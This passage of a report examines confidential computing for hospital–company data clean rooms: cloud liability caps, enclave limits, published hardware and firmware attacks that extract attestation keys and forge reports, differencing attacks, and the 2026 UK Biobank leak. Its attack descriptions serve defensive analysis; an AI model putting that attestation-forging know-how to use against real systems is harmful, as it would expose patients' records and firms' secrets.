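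For customers in the EU, the exclusions and the cap do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This exception could be worth the full $20 million, but the company would have to prove what happened inside AWS. If an employee stole the algorithm for private gain, the parties would also dispute whether the misconduct was AWS's or only the employee's. The Customer Agreement has no such exception for US customers. It preserves only liability that the law does not allow the parties to limit, which in many states includes liability for deliberate wrongdoing.

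The hospital could even end up owing AWS money. Patients have no contract with AWS, so the cap does not bind them, and they could try to sue AWS directly. But section 7.1 requires a customer to cover AWS's losses from outsiders' claims about the customer's use of the services, and the cap does not apply to those payments. If patients won $3 million from AWS, AWS could demand $3 million from the hospital, while the hospital could recover at most a year's fees from AWS. The hospital would have some defences. In the EU, the duty to cover AWS's losses does not apply to the extent that AWS's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused them, and many US courts require explicit wording before making one party pay for another's negligence.

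AWS does hold customers liable without limit for some misplaced data. Its Diode service moves files between regions with different security classifications. A customer that sends classified data to the wrong region must pay Amazon's clean-up costs, and section 95.2 of the Service Terms exempts that debt from every cap in the customer's agreements with AWS.

There is still a reasonable case for a cap. AWS doesn't know what its customers' data are worth, and one flaw in Nitro could expose many customers at once. If the chance of a $20 million leak is one in a thousand per year, the expected annual loss is $20,000, so full cover would add at least 40 per cent to a bill of $50,000. The company knows the value of its algorithm and can buy insurance for it. But with a cap this low, the threat of damages gives AWS almost no reason to prevent the leak, so the incentive has to come from its reputation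 and its regulators.

### Other providers and negotiated caps

Snowflake offers a managed account to participants who want to join a clean room but have no Snowflake contract. Its April 2024 terms for these accounts limit each side's total liability to $50,000, whatever the participant has paid. For a participant that pays very little, this is far better than AWS's formula. Snowflake also accepts a duty to protect the participant's data with at least reasonable care, which is a clearer promise than AWS's section 96.

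However, Snowflake's cap still limits liability for ordinary leaks of customer data, because the exception for breaches of confidentiality leaves out those that concern the participant's uploaded data. The terms also define "Data Protection Claims", but the liability clauses never use the term. It may be left over from a contract with a separate limit for such claims. A US hospital could not use the account for patient records, because the terms forbid data covered by the federal health privacy law and exclude all liability for such data.

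Google's and Microsoft's standard cloud terms in force in 2024 were closer to AWS's, limiting liability to roughly a year's fees. Microsoft removed the limit for breaches of confidentiality but, like Snowflake, kept it for claims about customer data.

Large customers can negotiate a separate, higher limit for data breaches, which lawyers call a super-cap and usually set as a multiple of annual fees. AWS's European addendum allows for customers who have an agreement other than the standard one, so individual contracts do exist. These contracts are normally confidential, and there is no reliable public figure for how often AWS agrees to a higher cap or how high it will go. Even a generous multiple would leave most of the loss in the example uncovered, because the cap would have to be 400 times the annual fees to reach $20 million.

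| The company's position | Most it can recover | Share of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, with $50,000 paid for Clean Rooms | $50,000 | 0.25% |
| AWS, with the hospital paying for the runs and the company paying $500 | $500 | 0.0025% |
| Snowflake managed account, any fees | $50,000 | 0.25% |
| A negotiated cap of five times annual fees of $50,000 | $250,000 | 1.25% |
| AWS customer in the EU, gross negligence proven | No cap | Up to 100% |

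In each of the first four rows, the exclusions for particular kinds of loss could reduce the figure further.

### Terms that change after signing

Under section 10 of the Customer Agreement, AWS can change the agreement at any time by posting a new version on its website. Customers are responsible for checking the site, and they accept a change by continuing to use the services. AWS promises twelve months' notice before it discontinues a major function and 90 days' notice of adverse changes to its uptime commitments. It promises no general notice period for changes to the liability clauses. Snowflake commits to reasonable notice of material changes, but a participant's only option if it objects is to leave.

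Until July 2026, section 92.3 of the terms for AWS Clean Rooms required AWS to delete everybody's content from a shared dataset if any participant asked for its own to be deleted. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026), a record from a service that tracks such documents, describes the replacement. AWS will now end access to a participant's content, or delete it from intermediate tables (which hold the results of earlier steps), when the participant deletes that content, removes a resource or withdraws permission to use the content in those tables. The details are in the Clean Rooms documentation.

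ConductAtlas rates the change as neutral for users, which seems slightly generous. One participant can no longer delete another's contribution, which is an improvement. But ending access to data doesn't delete it, and AWS has moved the details into documentation that it can edit without changing the contract. A hospital that has promised its patients deletion should check what the documentation currently provides. Neither version of the terms covers a report that the company has already downloaded.

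ConductAtlas lists at least six changes to the Service Terms between the start of July and early October 2026. Many such changes are minor. An August revision of the Customer Agreement, according to ConductAtlas (2026), only tidied up the table of AWS companies that sign with customers in different countries. Still, each participant should save a dated copy of the terms with the attestation report from every run, to show which version applied on the day of a leak.

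### Why there is no contract with the chip maker

If the leak came from a flaw in an AMD or Intel processor, the company would usually have no contract under which to sue the manufacturer. The provider buys the processors, often inside servers that another firm has assembled, and the company only rents time on them. The chip maker's warranty goes to a buyer further up the supply chain and typically promises repair, replacement or a refund for a defective part, none of which would make the algorithm secret again.

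Even a direct warranty might not help, because chip makers exclude some physical attacks from what their enclaves are meant to withstand. A chip that failed under such an attack would still meet its specification.

The company could sue for negligence, which requires no contract. In the United States, the economic loss rule would be an obstacle. Under this rule, courts generally refuse to make a manufacturer pay for purely financial harm from a defective product, and the loss of a trade secret is financial harm. A new EU product liability law covers both software and hardware sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, not hospitals or companies.

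The provider has a contract somewhere along the supply chain, but it has little reason to pursue a participant's loss. If AWS owes the company at most $50,000, it has only that sum and its own costs to recover from the chip maker, so the caps protect the chip maker too. AWS's disclaimers and limits also cover its "licensors", which might include a chip maker that licenses firmware to AWS.

A participant that wants a claim against the chip maker could buy its own servers and negotiate a warranty, or ask the cloud provider to pass on any rights the provider has against its suppliers. Buying servers gives up the convenience of the cloud, and the other participant may not trust a machine that the buyer controls. Getting the provider to pass on its rights requires far more bargaining power than a startup with a $50,000 cloud bill is likely to have.

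## Which kinds of misuse can the hardware stop?

The provider's terms would repay only a small part of a large loss, and the chip maker usually owes the participants nothing, so much depends on what the hardware can prevent. An enclave is good at keeping the provider's staff and software out of memory, and at denying data to programs that nobody approved. It does much less to stop misuse by people with authorized access. In the table, "only recorded" means that the misuse can go ahead but leaves a log entry or signed statement that might later serve as evidence.

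| Misuse | Prevented by the enclave | Only recorded | Left to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator reads memory | Yes, if the hardware has no flaw | No | Whatever a flaw exposes |
| A participant runs unapproved code | Yes, if the program is fixed | Commands in a live session, if the software logs them | Commands that break the agreement |
| Permitted results reveal too much | No, but the approved program can add noise or withhold answers | Queries and answers | Identifying someone from the answers |
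| A participant uses a result for a forbidden purpose | No | The download, but not the use | The use |
| An authorised user shares credentials | No | Log-ins, under the authorised user's name | The sharing and what follows from it |
| A participant supplies false data | No | A fingerprint of the data, if the program takes one | The falsehood |
| Someone with physical access attacks the machine | Only while the machine is switched off | Rarely | Nearly everything |
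| A government compels the provider or chip maker | Only if the order reaches no further than the provider's software | Rarely, and perhaps in secret | A challenge to the order |

### The operator and the program

If the hardware works, an operator who copies the memory of the hospital's enclave gets only encrypted data. The operator may still learn something by observing the enclave from outside, such as how long each step of the program takes. Researchers reported that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from Intel's confidential virtual machines by observing them from outside. Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026) responds that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if its programmers follow Intel's guidelines. In the heart failure example, the company wrote the algorithm and keeps it secret, so the hospital cannot check whether the programmers followed the guidelines.

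Unapproved code is easier to deal with. A program with the wrong measurement never receives the decryption keys, so it cannot read the data. This works well for a fixed program like the accuracy test, but many analysts want to open a session inside the enclave and type new commands. *INTCC* (2026), which proposes a framework for such sessions, explains that attestation authenticates only the enclave's initial state and cannot be used to approve in advance what an analyst does afterwards. The software inside can restrict the commands or log them, but someone then has to read the log. The analyst may not trust that person, since a full log could reveal the method of analysis.

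### What authorised people can still do

Suppose the approved program answers counting questions. The company asks how many of the 10,000 patients have heart failure, and gets 412. It then asks the same question about everyone except men born on 3 May 1951, and gets 411. If the company knows that only one patient fits that description, it has learned that he has heart failure. Both answers comply with the sample contract's ban on figures that describe between one and ten patients.

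*Differentially private quantum sensor networks* (2026) calls this a differencing attack. It also describes linkage attacks, which combine data from several sources. In 1997, for example, Latanya Sweeney used public information to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names.

Differential privacy is a defence against both. The program adds random noise to its answers, so that they depend very little on any one person. Formally, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers,

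Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*],

where *M* is the program with its noise and ε (epsilon) is a number that the participants choose. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. For a count, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 patients, which hardly matters in a count of 412. But the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 4, so a gap of one patient tells the company very little.

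The protection weakens with each answer because the values of ε add up. Two answers at 0.5 give a total of 1, so the program needs an overall limit. Attestation can show the hospital that the enclave loaded the agreed program with its noise and its limit, but the hospital still has to decide whether ε is small enough. Merely allowing fewer questions is not a safe substitute, because attackers can also infer information about individuals from a small, fixed set of statistics. *DeSIA* (2025) studies such attacks.

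The hardware cannot stop an engineer from using the report to retune the algorithm once the report has left the enclave. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists securing data that has left the protected area among the problems the technology does not solve.

The participants can reduce this risk by releasing less information. If the company just has to show a regulator that its algorithm is at least 90 per cent accurate, the program can output only "yes" or "no", and an engineer could do very little retuning with that.

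Credentials are a weak point in any system with human users. Enclave software can check a password or a cryptographic key, but it cannot identify the person typing. If an analyst lends her log-in to a colleague, the log shows her name, though it may also contain signs of sharing, such as two simultaneous sessions from different cities. A physical security key makes sharing less convenient, but she can lend that too, or let the colleague look over her shoulder.

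Attestation also doesn't show that the inputs are what the parties claim they are. The hospital might leave out its difficult cases, or the company might submit a better algorithm than the one it sells. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, confidential computing can strengthen the evidence of where an input came from, but it doesn't make the input trustworthy. The program can at least include a fingerprint of each input in its signed output. If the algorithm on sale has a different fingerprint, the company has to explain what changed. For the patient records, the fingerprint only shows which file the hospital supplied, and an auditor would have to compare that file with the original charts to check its accuracy.

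### Physical access and government orders

AMD's design protects against a technician who handles a server while it is switched off, but not one who tampers with it while it is running. Asad and colleagues point out that in most clouds one company both houses the machines and runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust that company to house the machines but not to run the hypervisor. Physical security consists of locks, cameras and staff rules, which are the kind of administrative control that enclaves were supposed to make less important. The provider also keeps the records of who entered the building.

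The hardware can protect data from some government orders but not others. If a court orders the provider to copy the enclave's memory, and the provider can reach that memory only through the hypervisor, it has nothing readable to hand over. But a government with authority over both the provider and the chip maker could order them to cooperate. The chip maker signs the processor's firmware and controls the keys behind its certificates, so it could be forced to vouch for an enclave that did not exist. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a participant worried about the US government gains little by switching between them.

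The government may not need the chip maker if it can get physical access to the server. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists access compelled by law enforcement or governments among the ways an attacker could get it, along with data centre insiders and tampering during delivery.

### Attacks that require access to the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 and says that hobbyists could assemble it from second-hand parts. An earlier estimate for comparable equipment was about $170,000. The researchers tested the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists more Intel processors,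 namely fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6.

On Intel's processors, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With those keys they could sign false reports. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine. This is a serious leak, but it does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD's attestation. AMD's newest protection against a malicious hypervisor, ciphertext hiding, was switched on and did not prevent the leak.

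The attack also affected NVIDIA's graphics processors, although the researchers did not break the NVIDIA chip. They presented an attestation from a graphics processor in a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads with no enclave protection. The NVIDIA attestation could be genuine, but if the Intel attestation is forged, the customer has no reliable proof that the attested chip is in the machine doing the work. A secure test of a large AI model in an enclave therefore depends on the ordinary processor as well as the graphics processors.

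The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because a provider that used it successfully would have no reason to tell anyone.

Both chip makers replied that their products were not designed to withstand the attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, "since physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel said that the research did not change its earlier statement on such attacks. The position is consistent, and a chip maker cannot secure the buildings where its customers run its chips. But many customers buy confidential computing to avoid relying on the provider, and this exclusion makes them rely on it for physical security.

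A cheaper attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. The parts for the device cost $159, excluding labour and research, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install it. The attack affects Intel's and AMD's enclaves on DDR5 servers. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to read a protected machine's memory and forge attestation, and the victim's attestation status did not change.

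### Attacks by software alone

The chip makers' exclusion does not cover attacks that work without opening the server. In May, Shen and Qin (2026) reported such an attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. It targets EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed, a secret fused into each chip from which its attestation keys are derived. Anyone who has a chip's seed can forge a valid attestation report for that chip and for any firmware version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one Milan model, the EPYC 7413, and do not claim that it works on later generations.

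AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage as a "legacy attack" that firmware has blocked since 2021. Shen and Qin reproduce a reply from an AMD specialist who saw no need to act on the extraction because it depends on the flaw used in the first stage.

This answer would satisfy a company that owns its servers and keeps them updated. It is much less satisfactory for a cloud customer, because the design assumes a hostile host, and the host controls which firmware the server runs. The attestation report would normally reveal old firmware, but a host with the root seed can sign a report that claims the latest version. The hospital should therefore refuse attestation from Milan processors unless it trusts whoever runs them. It can do this because AMD's certificates identify the processor line.

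Later AMD processors have had software problems too. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, disclosed a flaw called Fabricked in April 2026. It gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let the host forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time. In November, researchers at the same university published Mior, a separate flaw with similar effects. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on a current Zen 5 processor, again with ciphertext hiding on.

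XCA's *Mior* (2026) classes its attack as software-only, though the attacker also needs control of a device attached to the server, such as a graphics card. Cloud providers have many such devices. Skyfall, published in the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine but did not forge attestation.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where researchers showed it | Forged attestation |
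|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and equipment under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | Yes, on Intel; NVIDIA's check also passed |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host's software | AMD EPYC | Yes |
| Root seed extraction, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | Yes, for any firmware version |
| DDRop, September 2026 | A brief visit, $159 in parts and control of the host's software | Intel and AMD on DDR5 | Yes, on Intel TDX |
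| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (start-up firmware) and an attached device | One AMD Zen 5 processor | Yes |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD EPYC | No |

All of these attacks require control of the server, which an ordinary outsider does not have. An enclave still protects the hospital well against a curious administrator or an intruder who breaks into the hypervisor but knows none of these techniques. It is poor protection against a provider that would attack its own machines to get the records.

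### Why one stolen key is enough

A valid signature on an attestation report shows that someone signed the report with a key that the chip maker has certified. It proves that the chip was the signer only if the key has never left the chip, and the whole procedure depends on that assumption.

A thief with a copy of the attestation key can write the report himself. He enters the measurement of the agreed program, states that debugging is off, adds the random number that the hospital has just sent, and puts his own public key in place of the enclave's. The report passes every check, so the hospital encrypts the key to its records with the thief's public key and sends it to him. He does not need an enclave, and he can do this on any number of computers with the attestation key from a single chip. *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for digital credentials that depends on enclaves, acknowledges that extracting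 an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

An attestation key stolen from one server does not unlock the records in an enclave on another, because attestation keys do not encrypt memory. The thief can exploit the key only if somebody trusts a false report.

AMD tries to contain the theft of a key by giving each firmware version a different one. In simplified form, the chip starts from its root seed and applies a one-way function *H* again and again:

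*s*₂₅₅ = root seed, and *s*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵥ).

Firmware version *v* receives only *s*ᵥ, from which it derives its signing key. If a thief steals *s*₂₀ through a flaw in version 20 and AMD then releases version 21, he can't sign as version 21, because getting *s*₂₁ from *s*₂₀ would require running *H* backwards, which is not feasible. Customers who insist on version 21 are therefore safe from him. But a thief who has the root seed can compute *s*₂₁ by applying *H* 234 times. The May 2026 result is worse than an ordinary leak because, on an affected chip, requiring newer firmware no longer excludes the thief.

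Some attackers may be able to read a customer's data without stealing a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an enclave's attestation to the customer's connection. None prevented a relay attack, in which the customer checks a genuine enclave but ends up encrypting the data for a compromised machine. The enclave's public key is included in the attestation report to rule out a machine in between, so this safeguard is weaker than it appears. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

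In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so any effect on attestation is unknown.

### What the vendors offer

The main remedy for flaws in software and firmware is an update that the customer can verify. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers Fabricked, lists fixes for four lines of server processor from November and December 2025, months before the public disclosure. For each fix, it gives the minimum version number that a customer should find in the attestation report. Customers can check in the same way for AMD's fix to an earlier flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode. Unless somebody raises the minimum version in the hospital's own checking software, the hospital will go on releasing its records to machines with a known flaw.

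Updates also take time to reach servers. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated 12 August, but the company planned to deliver the full platform update to server makers only in December, according to The Hacker News. The server makers then have to pass it on to providers, who install it. A hospital starting a project this month should ask its provider for the installation date.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but they have made some exceptions. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's current firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and reports the result in the attestation. AMD supplied extra protection against a physical attack that it maintained was outside its threat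 model, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Programmers can also write software that leaks less through encrypted memory, though The Hacker News reports that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive.

After TEE.fail, some services began to check where a chip is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe two ways to do this: a customer can demand evidence that the processor is in a known cloud company's data centre, or can keep a list of individual processors in secure places and refuse all others. Both methods work against a stranger who has stolen a key from a second-hand chip, and they matter most for services that accept enclaves from anonymous operators. They don't protect against a dishonest provider, because its processors are in the right building and on the list.

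A chip maker can also revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but it first has to learn of the leak, and a careful thief will not publish the key.

A lasting solution would need new memory encryption. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers had stronger protection against this kind of attack but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. To cover up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a simpler method that always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. Chuang and colleagues regard combining the older protection with the larger memory as an open research problem, and expect such physical attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

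## How would anyone find out that the agreement had been broken?

A contractual penalty deters the company only if the hospital has a fair chance of discovering the misuse. Once a result has left the enclave, the hardware does little to raise that chance, so the hospital has to rely on some mix of paper audits, site inspections, logs, attestation records, planted records and informants.

The best evidence on how well such methods work comes from UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, sellers offered some of the data on a Chinese website, and UK Biobank learned of it from an anonymous email. An official audit had rated the risk as low thirteen months before the listing. The main account is an Oversight Committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June.

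### A restricted cloud platform, not an enclave

Universities, hospitals and companies around the world apply to use UK Biobank's data. Each institution signs a data use agreement, called a Material Transfer Agreement, that limits use of the data to an approved project, forbids passing them on and requires deletion when the project ends. Researchers receive the data without names, addresses or NHS numbers.

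From 2012, researchers downloaded their own copies of UK Biobank's data. UK Biobank opened an online Research Analysis Platform in 2021 and in 2024 made it the default way to use the data. The US firm DNAnexus runs the platform on AWS servers in England. The platform is a restricted cloud environment without a hardware enclave, so its protection depends on ordinary software settings.

The case is still relevant to confidential clean rooms because the misuse came through valid accounts and an export function that worked as designed. An enclave running the same software would have exported the same files, and its attestation would have been correct.

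### What the auditors checked in 2025

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, supplies many of UK Biobank's medical records and has a contractual right to audit it. From 17 to 25 March 2025, its auditors checked whether UK Biobank and the firms that process data for it were following NHS England's contract and UK Biobank's own policies. They conducted their interviews by video.

The auditors drew a random sample of 25 recipient institutions from a complete list that UK Biobank supplied, making sure that it included foreign recipients, closed projects and recipients who had downloaded NHS data to their own systems. One of the 25 was in China. The auditors read UK Biobank's papers on each recipient, such as the signed agreement, application, approval record and latest annual report. Six of the 25 had not completed their latest annual report, and the auditors accepted UK Biobank's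 explanations. Their published method does not include contacting the recipients or examining their computers.

They found two breaches of NHS England's terms, which they called nonconformities:

1. UK Biobank's documents did not mention its duty to notify NHS England immediately of any security incident.
2. When a recipient reported that it had destroyed its data, UK Biobank did not require it to state the method or provide evidence of the process and the storage locations involved.

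The auditors rated the overall risk as low, the bottom of a four-step scale, but warned that they had checked only a sample and might have missed other breaches.

Access control and information transfer were within the scope of the audit, but the published report lists only problems. The lack of a finding about exports therefore does not show how closely anyone tested them, and it would be unfair to conclude that the auditors inspected the exports and wrongly passed them. The thefts may also have happened after the audit, since the Oversight Committee gives no dates for them. No file in UK Biobank's office would have shown that a student in China was using a colleague's password.

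The second finding did identify a real weakness. In June 2026, UK Biobank disclosed that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their data. The low rating looks more questionable for this problem than for the thefts, because the evidence was already in the files.

A sample of 25 also has limited power, however good the checks are. If a fraction *q* of recipients break the rules, a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them with probability

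1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If four of 1,500 recipients misuse the data, a sample of 25 has about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Even if the auditors could detect every breach in the sample, 25 clean results would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a misuse rate above 11 per cent, or about 170 of the 1,500 recipients.

### The anonymous email

On 14 April 2026, an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling participants' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Alibaba Group. Over the next three days, UK Biobank's staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three seemed to offer records of individual participants, and one of these described data on all 500,000. A fourth case emerged after the story became public.

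| Case | How UK Biobank learned of it | Where the data led | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listing | Anonymous email | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's credentials |
| Second listing | Its own search after the email | A screenshot led to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset led to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None that accounts for the screenshot |
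| Third listing | The same search | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |
| MUMDATA, a data training business | A second anonymous informant | The sample led to no particular project; a screenshot in training materials led to Soochow University | Still under investigation in June |

UK Biobank was already paying a firm to monitor the internet and the dark web, but none of its monitoring had found the listings. An independent risk expert appointed by the committee concluded that without the email, UK Biobank might never have known about the sale.

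Informants have a great advantage over the technical methods because they can notice data long after it has left the protected environment. But their help depends on luck. These sellers advertised in public, where a stranger could see them, but a thief with a single private buyer would have been much harder to notice. In the heart failure example, probably only the company's own staff would know that engineers had used the accuracy report to retune the algorithm. The hospital could therefore ask for a clause that gives those staff a contact outside the company and forbids retaliation against them.

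### How the records left the platform

In August 2024, UK Biobank finished marking its own files on the platform as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had created, because they need their results for publication. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings altered the participants' records and exported them as if they were results. The rules and the compulsory training forbade this, but nobody checked what was in the files.

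This gap was already known. UK Biobank had agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 that it would not put family doctors' records on the platform until it could check exports. It began to specify an automated system in March 2025, the month of the audit. It estimated that checking by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff. A month before the email, medConfidential, a British campaign group for medical privacy, complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it.

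The criticism refers to the Five Safes, a British framework for research on sensitive data. One of the five, "safe outputs", normally means that somebody screens results before export. The Oversight Committee's report describes UK Biobank's version as a review of researchers' publications. That review happens after export and covers only what researchers choose to publish, so it would never catch a file taken for sale.

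Ian Murray, the responsible minister, told the House of Commons that "this was a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation, according to a speech by Lord Clement-Jones in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). The hospitals' later explanations contradict this in at least two cases, where people who were not registered on the projects exported the data. The platform could not detect this because they used registered accounts.

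### What the logs can show

An access log normally records which account did what and when. DNAnexus monitors the platform and alerts UK Biobank to suspicious activity, such as unusual downloads, but only after it has happened. Earlier alerts prompted UK Biobank to add multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in. This keeps out a stranger with a stolen password, but not a colleague the account holder is willing to help.

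Automatic alarms also work poorly when theft is rare. Suppose researchers export 100,000 files a year and ten contain stolen records. An alarm that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other files will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged files will contain stolen records, and someone has to open them all to find out which ones do.

File size is not a reliable warning sign either. Immediately after the incident, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. But a plain text table with a seven-digit identifier and a four-character diagnosis code for each of 500,000 people is only about 6.5 megabytes, and compression would make it smaller. UK Biobank has since decided to check the contents of files.

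Logs are more useful once investigators know what to look for. By June, UK Biobank had obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 from its platform provider, though it warned that they might be incomplete and would take time to review. A hospital setting up a clean room should arrange to receive its own copy of the log during the work. If software inside an enclave writes the log and makes each entry depend on the one before, as AMD's chip does when it measures memory, the provider cannot later edit an entry undetected. Even this log would have listed the wrong person in at least two of the Chinese cases, and no log on the platform can record what happens to a file after the download.

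### What attestation records add

A saved attestation report can help narrow down the source of a leak, although it covers only the program that the enclave loaded, not what anyone later did with the output. Suppose all 10,000 of the hospital's records appear on a website. If the attested program could release only a one-page accuracy report, the records almost certainly did not leak through that program, and investigators should start with the hospital's own copies. The attestation report cannot clear the provider completely, because the provider could have attacked the hardware or someone could have forged the attestation.

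### Tracing leaked records to a recipient

UK Biobank replaces participants' names with code numbers. Its analysts could match the numbers in a seller's screenshot to the project that had received them, so every row in effect served as a marker. The hospital could do the same by giving each recipient a different set of code numbers.

But a thief can delete or change code numbers. An older method, used by owners of mailing lists to catch customers who reuse a list without paying, is to plant a few fictitious people among the real ones. Each recipient gets different fictitious people. If the hospital plants *m* of them and a fraction *f* of the rows later surfaces, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. With 20 fictitious patients among 10,000, that chance is 88 per cent for a leaked extract of 1,000 rows and about 10 per cent for a screenshot of 50 rows. The planted records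 must look realistic, and the program has to leave them out of its calculations or they will slightly distort the results.

Any kind of marker works only if the hospital can see the leaked data. UK Biobank posed as a buyer to get screenshots of the first listing, and its monitoring firm obtained an extract of the third. If the company keeps the data and uses them privately, the hospital never sees the markers. Markers also don't help if engineers only read the accuracy report.

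The second listing was hard to match to a project. Its screenshot contained code numbers from Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital's project, but the hospital's lead researcher contacted the seller, looked at the dataset and said it was not the one his project had received. UK Biobank's analysts examined a copy and traced it to the project in Shanghai. UK Biobank had still banned both Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, and may reconsider the bans when the investigation ends.

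A match identifies the project that received the data, but not the person who leaked it. One of the hospital's own employees might even have leaked it, because the hospital has the same marked copy. Before sharing the data, the hospital can give a third party a sealed list of its markers, which at least proves that it did not invent them afterwards.

### Old copies and site inspections

The platform's controls have no effect on copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. UK Biobank gives the following approximate figures:

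- 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the change of policy.
- 700 institutions have not confirmed deletion, although their agreements have expired.
- 200 institutions have exemptions that let them go on working with downloaded data.
- 1,200 projects still held old copies in April 2026 and may keep them until they finish, the last of them in April 2027.

UK Biobank's agreement gives it the right to audit whether data has been deleted, but it has relied heavily on annual reports in which each institution declares that it is complying. An institution can make that declaration in good faith while one of its students is sharing a log-in.

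Site inspectors can do better than this, because they can search servers, compare the list of account holders with the people who actually work on the project, and interview staff separately. They might well have found the shared accounts. But they can't prove that no copy exists on a private laptop or in an online storage account, and some of the Xianyu listings mentioned an online storage service. Inspections also take a lot of staff time. If two inspectors spent three days at each of the 700 institutions, the work would take 4,200 working days in total, or about 19 years for one person, not counting travel.

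In the Chinese cases, the hospitals largely investigated themselves. Tongji Hospital's lead researcher told UK Biobank that the hospital had checked all its locally stored data, inspected every storage device the temporary employee had used and found no other UK Biobank data. UK Biobank cannot verify this. The Oversight Committee acknowledges that its account of the incident relies heavily on such assurances and that nobody knows the sellers' motives.

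Audits have a further limit, which Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. They can establish who downloaded data and whether those people deleted their copies, but they come too late for data that have already leaked online. Researchers have repeatedly posted participants' records by accident when publishing their code. Lord Clement-Jones quoted an Oxford academic who had counted 198 known exposures between the summer of 2025 and April 2026. These accidents are the easiest kind of breach to detect, since anyone can search a public website, but strangers may have copied the files before UK Biobank gets them removed.

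### How the listings came down

UK Biobank wrote to three Chinese institutions by 17 April and sent the listings to Alibaba's published complaints address. It also hired a Chinese law firm to send removal notices. On 20 April, it asked the British government for help. By the next morning, the listings it had reported to the minister were gone, although a few new ones appeared and had to be removed too. UK Biobank credits the removals to Alibaba, which set up automatic searches for further listings, and to support from the British and Chinese governments.

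According to Collins, UK Biobank "were advised that no sales had been made". This is only limited reassurance, because Xianyu only carries advertisements and sellers deliver files by other means. A buyer and seller could have completed a sale privately, leaving no record of it on the site. The monitoring firm obtained an extract of participants' data linked to the third listing, so somebody was able to supply it.

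The sanctions were bans and demands to delete data. UK Biobank banned four hospitals: Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji. Second Xiangya belongs to Central South University, which has its own approved projects, and UK Biobank planned to ask the university to make sure the hospital complied. The committee's report mentions no claim for damages. A ban is quick and needs no court, but it matters little to a temporary employee who may never have meant to do research with the data.

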